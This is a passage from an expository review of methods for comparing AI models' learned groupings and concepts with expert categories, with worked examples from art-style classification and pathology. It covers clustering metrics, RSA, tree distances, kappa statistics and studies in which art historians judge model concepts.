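| {1,2} {3,4} {5,6,7,8} | 1 | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| {1,2} {3,4} {5,6} {7,8} | 1 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.36 |

The adjusted measures therefore penalise a finer scheme even if its extra distinctions are real. For example, paintings 1 and 2 might be Dutch Baroque and 3 and 4 Italian Baroque, a distinction that art historians also make. But homogeneity alone would be a poor substitute, because its score is perfect when every painting has its own cluster.

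Karbasi, Karbasi and Pottie (2026), in *Embedding-Based Educational Taxonomies*, tested whether finer groups could be useful. They took 32,792 school mathematics questions that experts had assigned to 162 skills, and clustered embeddings of the questions' text. With 300 clusters, homogeneity was 0.93 and completeness 0.72, so the clusters mostly divided the experts' skills into smaller parts. They then trained a program to predict whether a student would answer the next question correctly, using either the skills or the clusters as labels. Its AUROC was 0.737 with the skills and up to 0.784 with clusters. For one of the two embedding models, clusters did better than skills at all 48 settings, including some with fewer clusters than skills. Clusters that agreed more closely with the experts did not consistently give better predictions.

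The comparison shows that a grouping can differ from an expert scheme and still carry information that the scheme lacks. It doesn't show that the clusters are better for teaching, since questions with the same wording may simply be equally hard. In a second, smaller dataset, Karbasi and colleagues found that the largest category in the reference labels, with 22 per cent of the questions, was "noskill", a placeholder. A model that grouped those questions by content would have scored lower for doing so.

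### Comparing distances

Measures of grouping take no account of how far apart the groups are. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares these distances. Researchers average the representations of the items in each category, calculate the distance between every two categories, and do the same for the reference. With N categories, this gives two lists of N(N − 1)/2 distances. In the notation of Khaous and Wisniewski (2026), in *A Better Metric Will Not Save You*, the score is

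RSA(X, Y) = ρₛ(vec RDM_X, vec RDM_Y),

where each RDM is a table of distances, vec lists every distance in it once, and ρₛ is Spearman's rank correlation. Suppose art historians put Baroque and Rococo 1 unit apart, Rococo and Realism 3, and Baroque and Realism 4, and the distances in the model are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9. The order is the same in both, so the score is 1. The two systems can therefore have different scales and different numbers of activations.

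It is hard to say what the right distances between art styles are. Khaous and Wisniewski chose vowels because phoneticians can measure their arrangement from two resonances of the vocal tract. They compared this arrangement with 27 representations in 15 languages. The median score was 0.90 for trained speech and audio models, 0.85 for sound measurements that involved no learning, and 0.33 for a model trained on images. Networks with random weights reached 0.50, so a network's design alone can produce a score that high.

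The choice of categories also affected the results. Replacing some vowels with the same number of others changed the gap between two representations by 0.146 on average, whereas the advantage of training that the researchers wanted to measure was only about 0.055. Increasing the number of vowels from five to 28 made almost no difference. The ranking of models was stable under such choices, but the ranking of languages was not. An RSA score for five art styles, which is based on ten pairwise distances, might likewise change if a museum's collection contained five different styles.

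*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) adds that raw similarity scores can be biased when there are few items and many activations, and proposes calibrating them against chance. A high score may also reflect something simpler than style, such as colour. Researchers can test for this with partial RSA, which first removes what a third table of distances explains.

### Comparing trees

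An expert tree also implies distances. The cophenetic distance between two categories is the height at which their branches join. Suppose Baroque and Rococo join at height 1, and their common branch joins Realism at height 2. The cophenetic distances are then 1 for Baroque–Rococo and 2 for both of the other pairs. The cophenetic correlation compares these with the distances in the model:

r = Σ(dᵢⱼ − d̄)(cᵢⱼ − c̄) / √(Σ(dᵢⱼ − d̄)² · Σ(cᵢⱼ − c̄)²)

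Here dᵢⱼ is the model's distance between categories i and j, cᵢⱼ is the cophenetic distance, and a bar marks an average. If the model puts Baroque and Rococo 2 apart, Rococo and Realism 3, and Baroque and Realism 5, the correlation is about 0.76. The model gets the branching right, but the correlation is below 1 because the model puts Realism nearer to Rococo than to Baroque, a difference that a tree of this kind cannot represent.

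Most expert trees specify the branching but no heights, so researchers have to supply them. *Taxonomy-aware distances between scholarly topic profiles via an exact simplex embedding* (2026) derives the distance between two research topics from the lowest branch they share, and estimates initial heights from descriptions of the topics. According to the paper, the result still needs checking against experts' judgements of similarity.

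The Robinson–Foulds distance uses only the branching. Cutting an internal branch of a tree splits the tips into two sets, and the distance counts the splits that occur in one tree but not in the other:

RF = |S(T₁) \ S(T₂)| + |S(T₂) \ S(T₁)|

S(T) is the set of splits in tree T. For two trees with the same n tips, in which every branching is two-way, the largest possible value is 2n − 6, and dividing by this puts the score between 0 (identical) and 1. In *Morphology-Aware Multimodal Representation Learning for Insect Phylogenetic Reconstruction*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used the measure on trees of 44 genera of rove beetles, built from the representations of seven image models. Before any further training, the best model, DINOv2, scored 0.72 against the accepted tree and shared 8 of the 41 possible splits with it. The worst, BEiT v2, shared none but scored 0.91 instead of 1, which implies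 that the accepted tree leaves some of its branchings unresolved.

The measure can also exaggerate small differences. In a tree shaped like a comb, moving one genus from one end to the other can change every split and raise the score to 1, although the other 43 genera keep their arrangement. The quartet distance, which *Reconstructing Cell Lineage Trees from Phenotypic Features with Metric Learning* (2025) reports alongside it, is the share of all sets of four tips that the two trees arrange differently. In the comb example, only one in eleven of those sets contains the moved genus, so the quartet distance is at most 0.09.

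### One concept and one category

To compare a single learned concept with a single expert category, researchers treat its activation as a score and test whether items in the category score higher. AUROC depends only on how the items rank, so it needs no threshold. F1 does need one, because it compares the set of items that the concept selects with the set in the category:

precision = TP / (TP + FP), recall = TP / (TP + FN), F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

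TP is the number of selected items that belong to the category, FP is the number that do not, and FN is the number of category members that the concept does not select. AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, summarises the trade-off between precision and recall over all thresholds. Its chance level is the share of items that belong to the category, whereas AUROC's is always 0.5.

These measures can give very different scores for rare categories. Suppose 10 of 1,000 paintings are Rococo, and a concept ranks 40 other paintings first, followed by all 10 Rococo ones. The AUROC is 0.96, because each Rococo painting ranks above 950 of the 990 others. But the AUPRC is about 0.12, and the best threshold gives an F1 of only 0.33, because four out of five selected paintings are not Rococo. A concept can therefore have a high AUROC for a rare style or tumour type even when its highest-ranked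 examples do not belong to that category.

A narrow concept also gets a lower score. If a concept is active only on paintings 1 and 2 from the earlier example, its precision for the style {1, 2, 3, 4} is 1, but its recall is 0.5, so its F1 is 0.67.

When researchers search a large dictionary of features for the best match, some matches will be accidental. If four of eight paintings share a style, a feature with random activations has a 1 in 70 chance of ranking those four above the other four. Among 2,048 such features, about 29 would reach an AUROC of 1. Using more paintings makes accidental matches rarer, and testing the chosen feature on new paintings exposes them.

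### Agreement among experts

All these measures treat the expert labels as correct, but experts who apply the same scheme often disagree. If two pathologists give the same slide different grades, a model can't agree with both. A fairer standard than perfect agreement is the expert ceiling, the level at which experts agree with one another.

For two experts, Cohen's kappa works as it did for the paintings. It depends on how common the categories are, so values from different collections are hard to compare. Suppose two pathologists agree on 90 of 100 slides. If each of them calls half of the slides cancerous, kappa is 0.8. If each calls only 10 cancerous, kappa is 0.44, because two people who rarely say "cancer" would agree on most slides by chance.

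Ordinary kappa, like a flat list of styles, treats all errors as equal. Weighted kappa counts them as larger the further apart the grades are:

κ_w = 1 − Σ wᵢⱼOᵢⱼ / Σ wᵢⱼEᵢⱼ

Oᵢⱼ is the share of slides that one expert graded i and the other graded j, and Eᵢⱼ is the share expected by chance. With quadratic weights, wᵢⱼ = (i − j)², so a disagreement of two grades counts four times as much as a disagreement of one.

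Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to larger panels. For each item, it takes the share of pairs of raters who agree, averages this over the items to get P̄, and compares it with the agreement expected by chance, Pₑ = Σ pⱼ², where pⱼ is the share of all ratings in category j. Suppose three pathologists label four pieces of tissue as Gleason pattern 3 or 4. They all label one piece pattern 3 and another pattern 4, and they split 2–1 on the other two, once in each direction. All pairs agree on the first two pieces and one pair in three agrees on each of the others, so P̄ = 0.67. Each pattern receives half the ratings, so Pₑ = 0.5 and Fleiss' kappa is 0.33.

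Krippendorff's alpha is α = 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ, where Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. It works even if some experts skipped some items, and it can weight disagreements by their size. For the four pieces of tissue, alpha is 0.39. The small difference from Fleiss' kappa comes from a correction for sample size, which hardly matters in a large study.

Gleason grading is an example of such a ceiling. Pathologists assign regions of a tumour to patterns 3, 4 and 5, and the most extensive and the highest pattern in a biopsy determine its Grade Group, from 1 to 5. Zafeiriou and colleagues used 339 biopsy slides that up to three pathologists had graded, with 0 for no cancer. Quadratic weighted kappa ranged from 0.75 to 0.84 between two pathologists, and from 0.75 to 0.80 between the researchers' grading network and each pathologist on images from the main scanner.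 The researchers made six comparisons between the network and the pathologists and detected a difference in only one, where the network agreed with a pathologist less than another pathologist did.

A kappa of 0.80 between a model and a pathologist is therefore close to the highest value this comparison could show. But that ceiling is an estimate. The lowest kappa between pathologists came from 58 slides and has a 95 per cent interval of 0.61 to 0.86. The ceiling is also an average over easy and hard cases, so a model could match it while making errors on slides that no pathologist would get wrong.

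Comparisons of distances have a ceiling as well. *What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception* (2026) estimates it by correlating each participant's table of distances with the group's average table. This gives an upper bound if the average includes the participant and a lower bound if it doesn't. The upper bound is too high when the data are noisy, because each table contributes to the average it is compared with. According to *Vision Models Predict Urban Scene Appraisal with Limited Neural Alignment* (2026), the upper bound approaches 1/√n for n participants even if the data are pure noise. For that study's 61 participants, 1/√n is 0.128.

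### Keeping the disagreement

Researchers often combine several experts' labels by majority vote, which makes a 2–1 decision look as certain as a unanimous one. Soft labels keep the difference. Zafeiriou and colleagues had outlines of tissue structures from panels of three pathologists, and trained their system to predict what share of the panel had marked each small piece of tissue. The training error for a piece is

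−[y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)],

where y is the share that marked it and p is the prediction. If two of the three marked a structure, the error is smallest at p = 2/3, so the system does best to reproduce the experts' doubt. For the test, the researchers went back to a majority, and counted a structure as present if at least two pathologists had marked it.

The researchers compared their results with each pathologist separately on another collection, which they had not used for training. Their map of pattern 5 had an AUROC between 0.85 and 0.92 against six pathologists. A simpler classifier, trained with the same labels on the original representations, ranged from 0.54 to 0.97. If they had used only one pathologist as the reference, they could have judged this classifier nearly useless or nearly perfect, depending on which one they chose.

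### Human and model taxonomies of research papers

The pathologists disagreed about how to apply a shared scheme. People can differ much more when they also have to invent the categories. For *TaxoBench*, Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) collected 72 surveys of research on language models. Each survey's authors had arranged the papers they cited into a tree of topics, 3,815 papers in all. Zhang and colleagues gave language models the titles and abstracts of these papers and asked them to build a tree. For ten of the surveys, two graduate students did the same task without seeing the published tree.

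The researchers scored the lowest level of each tree with ARI and V-measure, which combines homogeneity and completeness as F1 combines precision and recall. They devised a score, Sem-Path, for the hierarchy. For each paper, it compares the two trees' chains of category names from the top down to the paper, using a language model's embeddings to measure how similar two names are. Each paper gets a penalty J, the sum of the differences between matched names plus 1 for each level without a match, and the score is the average of 1/(1 + J). They also calculated an edit distance, which is the total penalty for adding, deleting and renaming categories to turn one tree into the other, divided by the number of categories in both.

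| Comparison (ten surveys) | ARI | V-measure | Sem-Path | Edit distance (lower is closer) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student and student | 0.23 | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.32 |
| Student and survey authors | 0.46 | 0.77 | 0.54 | 0.30 |
| Model and survey authors | 0.36 | 0.76 | 0.28 | 0.77 |
| Model and model | 0.46 | 0.82 | 0.48 | 0.44 |

The students' average ARI of 0.46 against the survey authors combines very different scores, 0.70 for one student and 0.23 for the other. Finer splitting doesn't explain the difference, because they used similar numbers of categories, about 13 and 12 per survey. On Sem-Path, the same two students scored 0.55 and 0.53, so agreement with a single reference was much more stable for the hierarchy than for flat groups. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a gap in ARI can't show that models organise papers worse than people do, because the models' groupings matched the survey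 authors' more closely than the students' matched each other's.

Sem-Path is stable, but it depends mostly on the names and shape of the categories and only weakly on which papers they contain. When the researchers shuffled the papers in the survey authors' trees at random among the categories, the trees still scored 0.49, almost as much as one student's tree scored against the other's. Sem-Path also has no correction for chance. A tree with a single category for all papers scored 0.27, so the models' 0.28 is near the bottom of the usable range.

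The models scored lower partly because their trees were shallow, with about three levels compared with nearly five for the survey authors and students. Zhang and colleagues therefore merged the lower levels of the survey authors' trees to match the depth of each tree they scored. The model with the highest ARI then reached 0.41, while the students averaged 0.54 and did better on all ten surveys. When told to build about five levels, GPT-5 matched the survey authors' average depth, but two thirds of its lowest categories held a single paper, and its ARI fell from 0.29 to 0.15. In a separate test on 15 surveys, making GPT-5 use the same number of categories as the survey authors raised its ARI from 0.13 to 0.21, so part of its low score had come from splitting too finely.

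The students' results are a rough guide to the expert ceiling, because there were only two students and they were not the specialists who wrote the surveys. They may also have known some of the surveys, which averaged 355 citations, although the researchers told them not to look anything up. In the one example that Zhang and colleagues print in full, the human tree groups every paper as the survey authors did, under slightly different names. The models, which came from seven families, agreed with one another about twice as closely on ARI as the students did, so agreement between models is no evidence that their categories match the experts'.

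## Artistic style: vision-language models and art historians

An art historian can separately judge whether a concept extracted from a model is coherent, whether it is present in a given painting, and whether it is relevant to the painting's style. A concept is coherent if its strongest examples have something recognisable in common. A concept for loaves of bread would be coherent, and it would be present in Vermeer's *The Milkmaid*, which has bread on the table, but bread doesn't make a painting Baroque. A concept for figures against a dark background would be relevant to the Baroque, but it is absent from *The Milkmaid*, which is set in a bright room.

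Researchers only recently began to collect such judgements. Earlier studies compared a network's whole representation with a theory of style, or counted how often a model named the style correctly.

### Wölfflin's principles

In 1915 the Swiss art historian Heinrich Wölfflin described the change from Renaissance to Baroque art through five pairs of opposites. Renaissance pictures tend to be linear, with clear outlines, while Baroque ones are painterly, with edges that dissolve into light and colour. Renaissance artists tended to arrange figures in planes parallel to the picture's surface, and Baroque artists led the eye into depth. Renaissance compositions tend to be closed, or complete within the frame, while Baroque ones are open and seem to continue beyond it. The last two pairs are multiplicity and unity, and absolute and relative clarity.

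In *The Shape of Art History in the Eyes of the Machine*, Elgammal, Mazzone and colleagues (2018) compared these principles with what networks learn from style labels. They trained several networks to sort 76,921 paintings from WikiArt into 20 styles, using only the images and the style names. They then added two smaller layers near the output, which forced the networks to use fewer independent quantities, and applied PCA to the networks' representations of 1,485 paintings from another collection. The two main directions accounted for 60 to 74 per cent of the variation.

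The networks placed the paintings in roughly chronological order, although they had received no dates. In one network, the paintings formed a circle that ran from the Renaissance through the Baroque and Impressionism to abstract and Pop Art. A painting's position around the circle correlated with its date at 0.69, and the figure for other networks ranged from 0.57 to 0.77. The labels did not give the sequence of styles either, so the order must have come mainly from visual similarities between neighbouring periods. It also appeared in networks that had started from random weights, so earlier training on photographs does not explain it.

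Art historians had rated 1,000 of these paintings on each of Wölfflin's pairs. The direction with the most variation correlated best with planar versus recessional composition, at 0.37 to 0.53 depending on the network, and the next correlated best with linear versus painterly style, at 0.26 to 0.48. Elgammal and colleagues concluded that scientific methods can verify art historians' theories of style change, which is more than these figures support. Even a correlation of 0.53 leaves more than 70 per cent of the variation in the ratings unexplained. The leading direction also separated figurative from abstract art, so it may have had little to do with depth.

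The networks' representations matched Wölfflin's theory better for the two periods he wrote about. Another direction, which separated Renaissance from Baroque paintings, correlated weakly (0.16 to 0.36) with four of his five pairs. But the direction that separated Impressionism from Post-Impressionism had almost no linear correlation with any of them. The networks had evidently learned a distinction that Wölfflin's principles don't describe.

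These networks had learned from style labels. *WP-CLIP* (Ghildyal, Wang and Liu, 2025) tested whether CLIP, which learned from captions, also contained Wölfflin's distinctions. The researchers compared each image's embedding with the embeddings of two opposite words, such as "linear" and "painterly", and scored the image by which word was closer and by how much. For plain CLIP, the rank correlation between these scores and human ratings was between −0.06 and 0.06 for every pair. After they fine-tuned CLIP on 1,000 rated paintings, the correlation rose to between 0.30 and 0.57 on 800 computer-generated images that the model had not seen.

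Ghildyal and colleagues conclude that CLIP does not inherently capture Wölfflin's principles, but their test depends on the words as well as the images. Few captions use "linear" in Wölfflin's sense, so CLIP might represent the visual difference without connecting it to that word. A probe on the image embeddings alone could test whether CLIP represents the difference.

The researchers also showed pairs of generated images to Gemini 2.5 Pro, a leading model at the time, and asked which was more linear, more closed and so on. On the harder pairs, it was right 85 per cent of the time for linear versus painterly, but only 50 per cent of the time, the level of chance, for the other four principles combined.

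### Naming styles

Vision-language models can name a painting's style without any training for that task. Strafforello, Soydaner and colleagues (2024), in *Have Large Vision-Language Models Mastered Art History?*, tested CLIP, LLaVA, OpenFlamingo and GPT-4o. Across WikiArt's 27 styles, GPT-4o was right for 52 per cent of the paintings and CLIP for 25 per cent. The best earlier network trained on WikiArt's labels reached 71 per cent. GPT-4o's accuracy rose to 65 per cent on a set of 147 well-known works selected by art historians, many of which are hard to assign to a single style.

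These percentages count all errors equally. GPT-4o labelled several of Picasso's Analytical and Synthetic Cubist works as Cubist, which counted as an error even though Cubism is the broader style that includes both. CLIP often confused Baroque with Rococo or Romanticism, which Strafforello and colleagues consider a sensible mistake because such styles are close in time and look similar. But it also classified the *Mona Lisa* as Minimalism, and they could find no logic in that error.

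GPT-4o's most striking error was to classify Frank Stella's *Marrakech* as Op Art, with which it shares geometric patterns and contrasting colours. Art historians class it as Color Field painting. Stella did not intend the visual vibrations of Op Art, and the painting has deliberate irregularities that are visible on close inspection. So the correct label depends partly on the artist's intention, for which the image gives only indirect evidence.

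A model may also identify a style correctly without relying much on how the painting looks. GPT-4o often gave the artist and title along with the style, so it may have recalled what people had written about the work. That would help explain why it scored higher on famous works than on WikiArt as a whole. In another test, when the researchers told LLaVA each painting's artist and date, its accuracy on a collection of museum paintings rose from 39 to 59 per cent with the same images.

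Accuracy alone gives little idea of which features of an image a model uses to identify its style. Schneider (2026), in *On the Explainability of Vision–Language Models in Art History*, notes that digital platforms already use CLIP to search art collections, often without a clear understanding of whether its embeddings encode form, subject matter or emotional effect.

### From whole paintings to patches

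Limpijankit and colleagues approached this problem by extracting concepts from models and asking art historians to judge them. They assembled three sets of images, each with five related styles:

| Set | Images | Styles |
|---|---|---|
| Early modern art | 2,500 | Baroque, Northern Renaissance, Realism, Rococo, Romanticism |
| Modern art | 2,500 | Abstract Expressionism, Color Field, Cubism, Fauvism, Minimalism |
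| Architecture | 1,500 | Art Nouveau, Baroque, Byzantine, Gothic, Romanesque |

The images and their style labels came from WikiArt. On the early modern set, Qwen3 matched WikiArt's label for 71 per cent of the images and GPT-5 for 69 per cent, compared with 20 per cent expected by chance. On a separate set of five very different styles, Qwen3 matched 93 per cent, so much of the difficulty lay in telling related styles apart. The researchers chose Qwen3 and the much less accurate LLaVA-1.5 for closer study because both models are open.

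Concepts extracted from whole paintings were not very informative, because many grouped pictures with a similar overall look without indicating which features they shared. The researchers then cut every image into a grid of 4 × 4 patches, had the model name the style of each patch, and factorised the resulting representations into 128 concepts. In one example, the model assigned a crowded black-and-white scene to the Northern Renaissance. The whole-image concept only linked the picture to similar scenes. The patch concepts separated its subject from its technique, and included distressed figures entangled with monsters, engraving with dense crosshatching, and landscapes with hybrid creatures.

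A patch is much simpler than a painting, and the model represents the two differently, so the researchers needed a way to connect them. They extracted 32 concepts from whole images as well, and measured which patch concepts occurred unusually often with each of these:

PMI = log [P(patch concept | image concept) / P(patch concept)]

If a patch concept occurs in 60 per cent of the images that have an image concept, but in only 20 per cent of all images, the ratio is 3 and the PMI is about 1.1. A new painting gets the patch concepts with the highest PMI for its strongest image concept. This indirect method can attach a concept that is common in similar paintings but missing from the painting itself, as happened with one of the three concepts for a *Temptation of St Anthony* by David Teniers the Younger.

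### The probe and the masking test

To find out which concepts go with which style, Limpijankit and colleagues trained a linear probe to predict the model's own answer for a patch, whether or not that answer was correct, from its concept activations. For Qwen3, the probe was accurate up to 95 per cent of the time at the final layer. This is less impressive because the representation is taken just before the model writes the style name. With only eight concepts instead of 128, a probe at a slightly earlier layer still reached 89 per cent. The number of concepts mattered more when the probe used only which concepts were active and not how strongly, with accuracy of 59 per cent for eight concepts and 85 per cent for 128.

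The masking test was an attempt to check, on whole paintings, whether the concepts also affect the answer. The researchers took images that the model had classified correctly and blurred four of the 16 patches, choosing those whose concepts had the highest probe weights for the style. In one Romantic seascape, these patches covered the ship, the blue water and the birds. The researchers then calculated how much the log-probability of the correct style had changed, averaged over all images of that style:

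Δ = average of [log p(style | masked image) − log p(style | original image)]

If the model's probability for "Romanticism" fell from 0.8 to 0.4, for example, the change would be −0.69. For comparison, the researchers blurred four random patches and, separately, four random patches that excluded the selected ones, repeating each test ten times. Blurring the selected patches had the largest effect in every setting, and the difference from random blurring was statistically significant in almost all of them.

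The selected regions affect the model's answer, but the concepts assigned to them may not be the reason. Blurring removes everything in a patch, and a patch with a ship probably contains more evidence of every kind than a patch of empty sky.

Another experiment isolated the concepts better, though only for single patches. The researchers left the image unchanged, subtracted a concept's direction from the model's representation, and then ran the rest of the model. Removing a concept tended to lower a style's probability more when the concept had a higher probe weight for that style (rank correlation −0.71). Together, the two experiments are good evidence that the concepts influence correct answers. Neither experiment included cases where the model was wrong, so the causes of its errors are less certain.

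### Six art historians judge the concepts

The research team included six art historians, some graduate students and some faculty. In their first study, three of them looked at the 24 strongest patches for each of the 128 concepts and rated from 1 to 5 how well the patches belonged together. Of these concepts, 93 (73 per cent) received a majority score of 3 or higher, where 3 meant moderate similarity with some shared elements. Sixty (47 per cent) received at least a 4, which meant clear visual similarity. The historians' ratings differed considerably, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.52. They did not rate random sets of patches for comparison, so it is hard to know how many unrelated patches would have seemed moderately similar.

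Most concepts combined form and subject matter to some degree. In one, all the strongest patches were Rococo and most showed details of women. A few had no theme that the historians could identify. Automatic labels tended to hide this. For one concept, the historians' labels were "no discernible correlation" and "human figures", but GPT-5.2 gave a detailed description of dimly lit interiors with strong backlighting.

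The other study measured whether concepts were present in artworks and relevant to their style. It used 50 early modern artworks, ten from each style, and the model had classified seven of each ten correctly. The historians first saw each work alone and named its style. They then saw three concepts, some that the model associated with the work and others chosen at random from its inactive concepts, without knowing which were which. They rated whether each concept was reflected in the work and how relevant it was to the style they had named. They then learned which style the model had chosen and rated how relevant the concepts were to that style. They could not change their earlier answers, so the model's choice could not influence those answers.

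| Majority judgement | Model's top concepts | Random concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Not reflected in the work | 17% (13 of 75) | 70% |
| Irrelevant to the model's style | 29% (22 of 75) | over 90% |
| Irrelevant to the historians' own style | 33% | over 90% |

The remaining 53 top concepts, or 71 per cent, were at least somewhat relevant to the model's style. The abstract of the paper's first version gave a higher figure, and the discussion in the latest version still gives 73 per cent, which doesn't match the paper's own counts. With only 75 concepts, the margin of error is about ten percentage points either way.

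The historians found about 30 per cent of the random concepts in the works but considered fewer than 10 per cent relevant to the style. Among the model's top concepts, they judged 22 irrelevant and only 13 absent, so at least nine were present in the work but irrelevant to its style. Some of the 13 absences may be due to the indirect route from image to patch concepts rather than to the model.

The random concepts were also an easy comparison because they were inactive in the work, so they were mostly absent from it and could hardly be relevant. A harder comparison would have used concepts that were active in the work but had little weight for its style. Without one, the study cannot show whether the model picks out what matters for a style or only registers what a picture contains.

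The historians did not always agree on the styles either. Fleiss' kappa among the six was 0.52, and Cohen's kappa between a historian and WikiArt averaged 0.55, so the historians agreed with WikiArt's labels about as much as they agreed with one another. The model matched WikiArt's labels on 35 of the 50 works, a kappa of about 0.63. This doesn't make it a better judge of style than the historians, because it may have encountered the labels during training and some of them are doubtful. The historians noted that the Realism and Romanticism images overlap, and Elgammal and colleagues had earlier removed WikiArt's Symbolism category because it contained so many mislabelled paintings.

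All six historians belonged to the team, so they had a stake in the method. In the first study, every concept came from the model, and outsiders might have been less generous. In the second, the historians did not know which concepts were the model's, so they could not easily favour those concepts. The results would be more convincing if independent art historians repeated both studies with more works and with labels from museum curators.

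### One concept, several styles

Limpijankit and colleagues examined cases in which the historians could not see why a concept mattered. One concept consisted mainly of black-and-white Romantic illustrations, in particular Gustave Doré's prints for Dante's *Divine Comedy*. The model relied on this concept when correctly assigning Dante Gabriel Rossetti's *The Garland* (1873) to Romanticism. The historians judged the concept irrelevant because Rossetti's picture differs from the prints in colour, medium and subject. It made sense to them when they considered it together with the other concepts active for the painting, because the group as a whole suggested Romanticism.

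The model used the same concept when it misclassified Pieter Bruegel the Elder's *The Triumph of Death*, a Northern Renaissance painting, as Baroque. According to the researchers, the model connects different aspects of one concept with different styles. They distinguish this from the common problem of features that respond to unrelated things, because the patches in this concept belong together. Doré's prints share a medium, a subject and a period, and any of these could link them to another picture.

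The researchers infer that the model internally combines concepts according to context, but their evidence doesn't establish this because they did not test the mechanism in these two cases. The concept might have been missing from the Rossetti and attached to it only through the whole-image concepts, or a different factorisation might have split it into several. Even so, the case shows a weakness in judging concepts one at a time. Art historians don't usually infer a style from a single feature, and a feature that seems irrelevant alone may count as evidence alongside others.

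### Forests and Romanticism

The other recurring mismatch involved subject matter. The model associated trees and forests with Romanticism much more strongly than the historians did. Nature is important in much Romantic art, but the historians did not think of Romanticism when they saw the forest concept alone. If forests are more common in the Romantic images than in the other four styles, the model may use them as a shortcut to predict the label, even if they are not typical of the style. This shortcut could lead it to mistake Baroque paintings, such as seventeenth-century Dutch landscapes, for Romantic ones.

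Subject matter may still have a place in judgements of style. In *The Status of Style*, the philosopher Nelson Goodman (1975) questions the common idea that style is what varies while content stays the same. Limpijankit and colleagues likewise count both form and content as part of style. The art historians objected only that forests, which appear in many Romantic paintings, are not characteristic of them. To learn this distinction from images alone, a model would need examples of forests without Romantic style and Romantic style without forests, such as forests in other styles and Romantic paintings without trees.

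### The dispute over style

Many art historians doubt that style is a sound basis for classification. Limpijankit and colleagues call style "a messy concept" and cite the art historian Béatrice Joyeux-Prunel, who in 2024 gave eight reasons to reject it and three to use it anyway. In *Style* (2003), Elsner recounts that the study of style dominated art history for most of the twentieth century and lost its standing after the 1970s and 1980s. He quotes an earlier admission by Meyer Schapiro, one of the leading theorists of style, that styles "resist systematic classification into perfectly distinct groups". If Schapiro was right, a model that had to choose one of five style names sometimes had no single correct answer.

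Elsner's own objection is that experts who group objects have to decide which resemblances count, because any two objects resemble each other in countless ways, including their weight and the kind of stone. He considers this decision subjective, and rightly so, although it can still be persuasive. On this view, the historians who found the forest concept irrelevant were applying a convention of their discipline, which another generation might revise. Their agreement with the model would then measure how far it has learned current conventions, not whether those conventions are correct.

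Elsner's main example is the Arch of Constantine in Rome, where sculptures from the second century stand beside others made around 315. Raphael and the sixteenth-century biographer Giorgio Vasari noticed the difference and took it as proof that art had declined. In 1901 the art historian Alois Riegl examined the same contrast and described the later reliefs as a new way of perceiving space, which led to medieval art. Both accounts start from the same grouping, so a network that separated the older reliefs from the newer ones would match both and give no reason to prefer either. Elsner also describes how German scholars before the Second World War went further and used style to assign works to races.

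He still keeps the concept. Bakoš, who has written about its history, quotes his conclusion: "If we abandon it entirely, we do so at our peril." Elsner argues that terms such as Baroque and Rococo are indispensable shorthand, and that scholars who reject the study of style still group objects by how they look.

In *Computational Formalism*, the art historian Amanda Wasielewski (2023) criticises the use of machine learning. She uses the term "computational formalism" for research that analyses the purely visual side of art with these methods, at a time when much of art history has turned to social and political questions. In a review of the book, also titled *Computational Formalism*, David Stork (2025) summarises several of her objections and replies to them. One objection is that the available images are a biased selection and include fakes and misattributed works. Stork answers that traditional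 scholars have always worked with biased selections too, and that public datasets and programs at least let others find and correct the errors.

Because WikiArt is open, Elgammal and colleagues were able to discover its faulty Symbolism labels in 2018. But Strafforello and colleagues were still testing models on all 27 of its styles, including Symbolism, in 2024, so a known error doesn't necessarily get corrected.

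Wasielewski also objects that clustering forces each painting into one category, although many belong to two or more. Stork replies that other methods allow partial membership, and that hierarchical methods can separate a figurative de Kooning from a Pollock drip painting at one level and group them as Abstract Expressionist at the next. This is a fair answer about the methods, and the factorisation that Limpijankit and colleagues used allows partial membership. Their evaluation was less flexible, because the model had to name one style and WikiArt supplied one correct answer.

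Wasielewski and Stork disagree most about the purpose of such work. Wasielewski notes that most art history today does not aim to identify works, and questions whether truth should have any place in the humanities. Stork thinks that questions such as who painted a picture have true answers, and that art historians should care about them. Style names don't fit either position well. An archival record could settle who painted a picture but not its style, yet the historians' kappa of 0.52 is well above chance, so their judgements about style aren't arbitrary.

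## Tissue and tumours: pathology models, pathologists and gene expression

Art historians can check a model's concepts only against their own judgement and the labels of their discipline. Pathologists can also check them against RNA, the working copies of the genes a cell is using. By measuring RNA point by point across a piece of tissue, researchers can identify the cell types present without relying on anyone's judgement. In 2026, researchers compared pathology models with what pathologists recognise, the categories pathologists have names for, and gene expression.

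The pathology models include foundation models such as UNI and Virchow2. A laboratory stains a thin slice of tissue, which turns cell nuclei purple and most other material pink, and then scans it. The scan is too large for a network to process at once, so researchers cut it into patches about an eighth of a millimetre wide. The models learned from millions of these patches by self-supervision, so they cannot match an expert category simply by reproducing labels from their training.

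### Features that pathologists recognise

In *Histoscope*, Hossain, Bell and colleagues (2026) tested whether two pathologists could make sense of an SAE's features. They used UNI's representations of patches from *SPIDER-colorectal*, a public collection of bowel tissue in 13 classes. Some classes are diagnoses, such as adenoma (a benign growth that can become cancerous) and adenocarcinoma (a cancer), each divided into low and high grade. Others are ordinary tissues such as fat and muscle. The SAE has 49,152 features, of which 250 are active for each patch, according to its download page (mnhcorp, *Histoscope UNI/SPIDER TopK SAE*).

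The researchers' tool, also called Histoscope, ranks features by how well they pick out a single class, using AUPRC, and labels them monosemantic or polysemantic. The pathologists judged panels of images for the features without knowing these labels. They confirmed all 50 features labelled monosemantic, but they also found a single recognisable meaning in 32 of the 38 labelled polysemantic, mostly because these features responded to a form of tissue that occurs in several diagnostic classes.

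For example, a feature might respond equally to every adenoma, whatever its grade, and to nothing else. The collection has 5,693 patches of low-grade adenoma and 5,493 of high-grade adenoma, so about half of the patches it picks out would belong to each class. Its AUPRC would be about 0.5 for each, although a pathologist would easily see what the patches had in common. Adenomas and cancers can also look alike at this scale, because they differ mainly in whether the tumour has invaded the tissue beneath, and a small patch may not show that. Diagnostic classes separate conditions that need different treatment, and even a distinctive form of tissue may not be enough to tell which condition the patient has.

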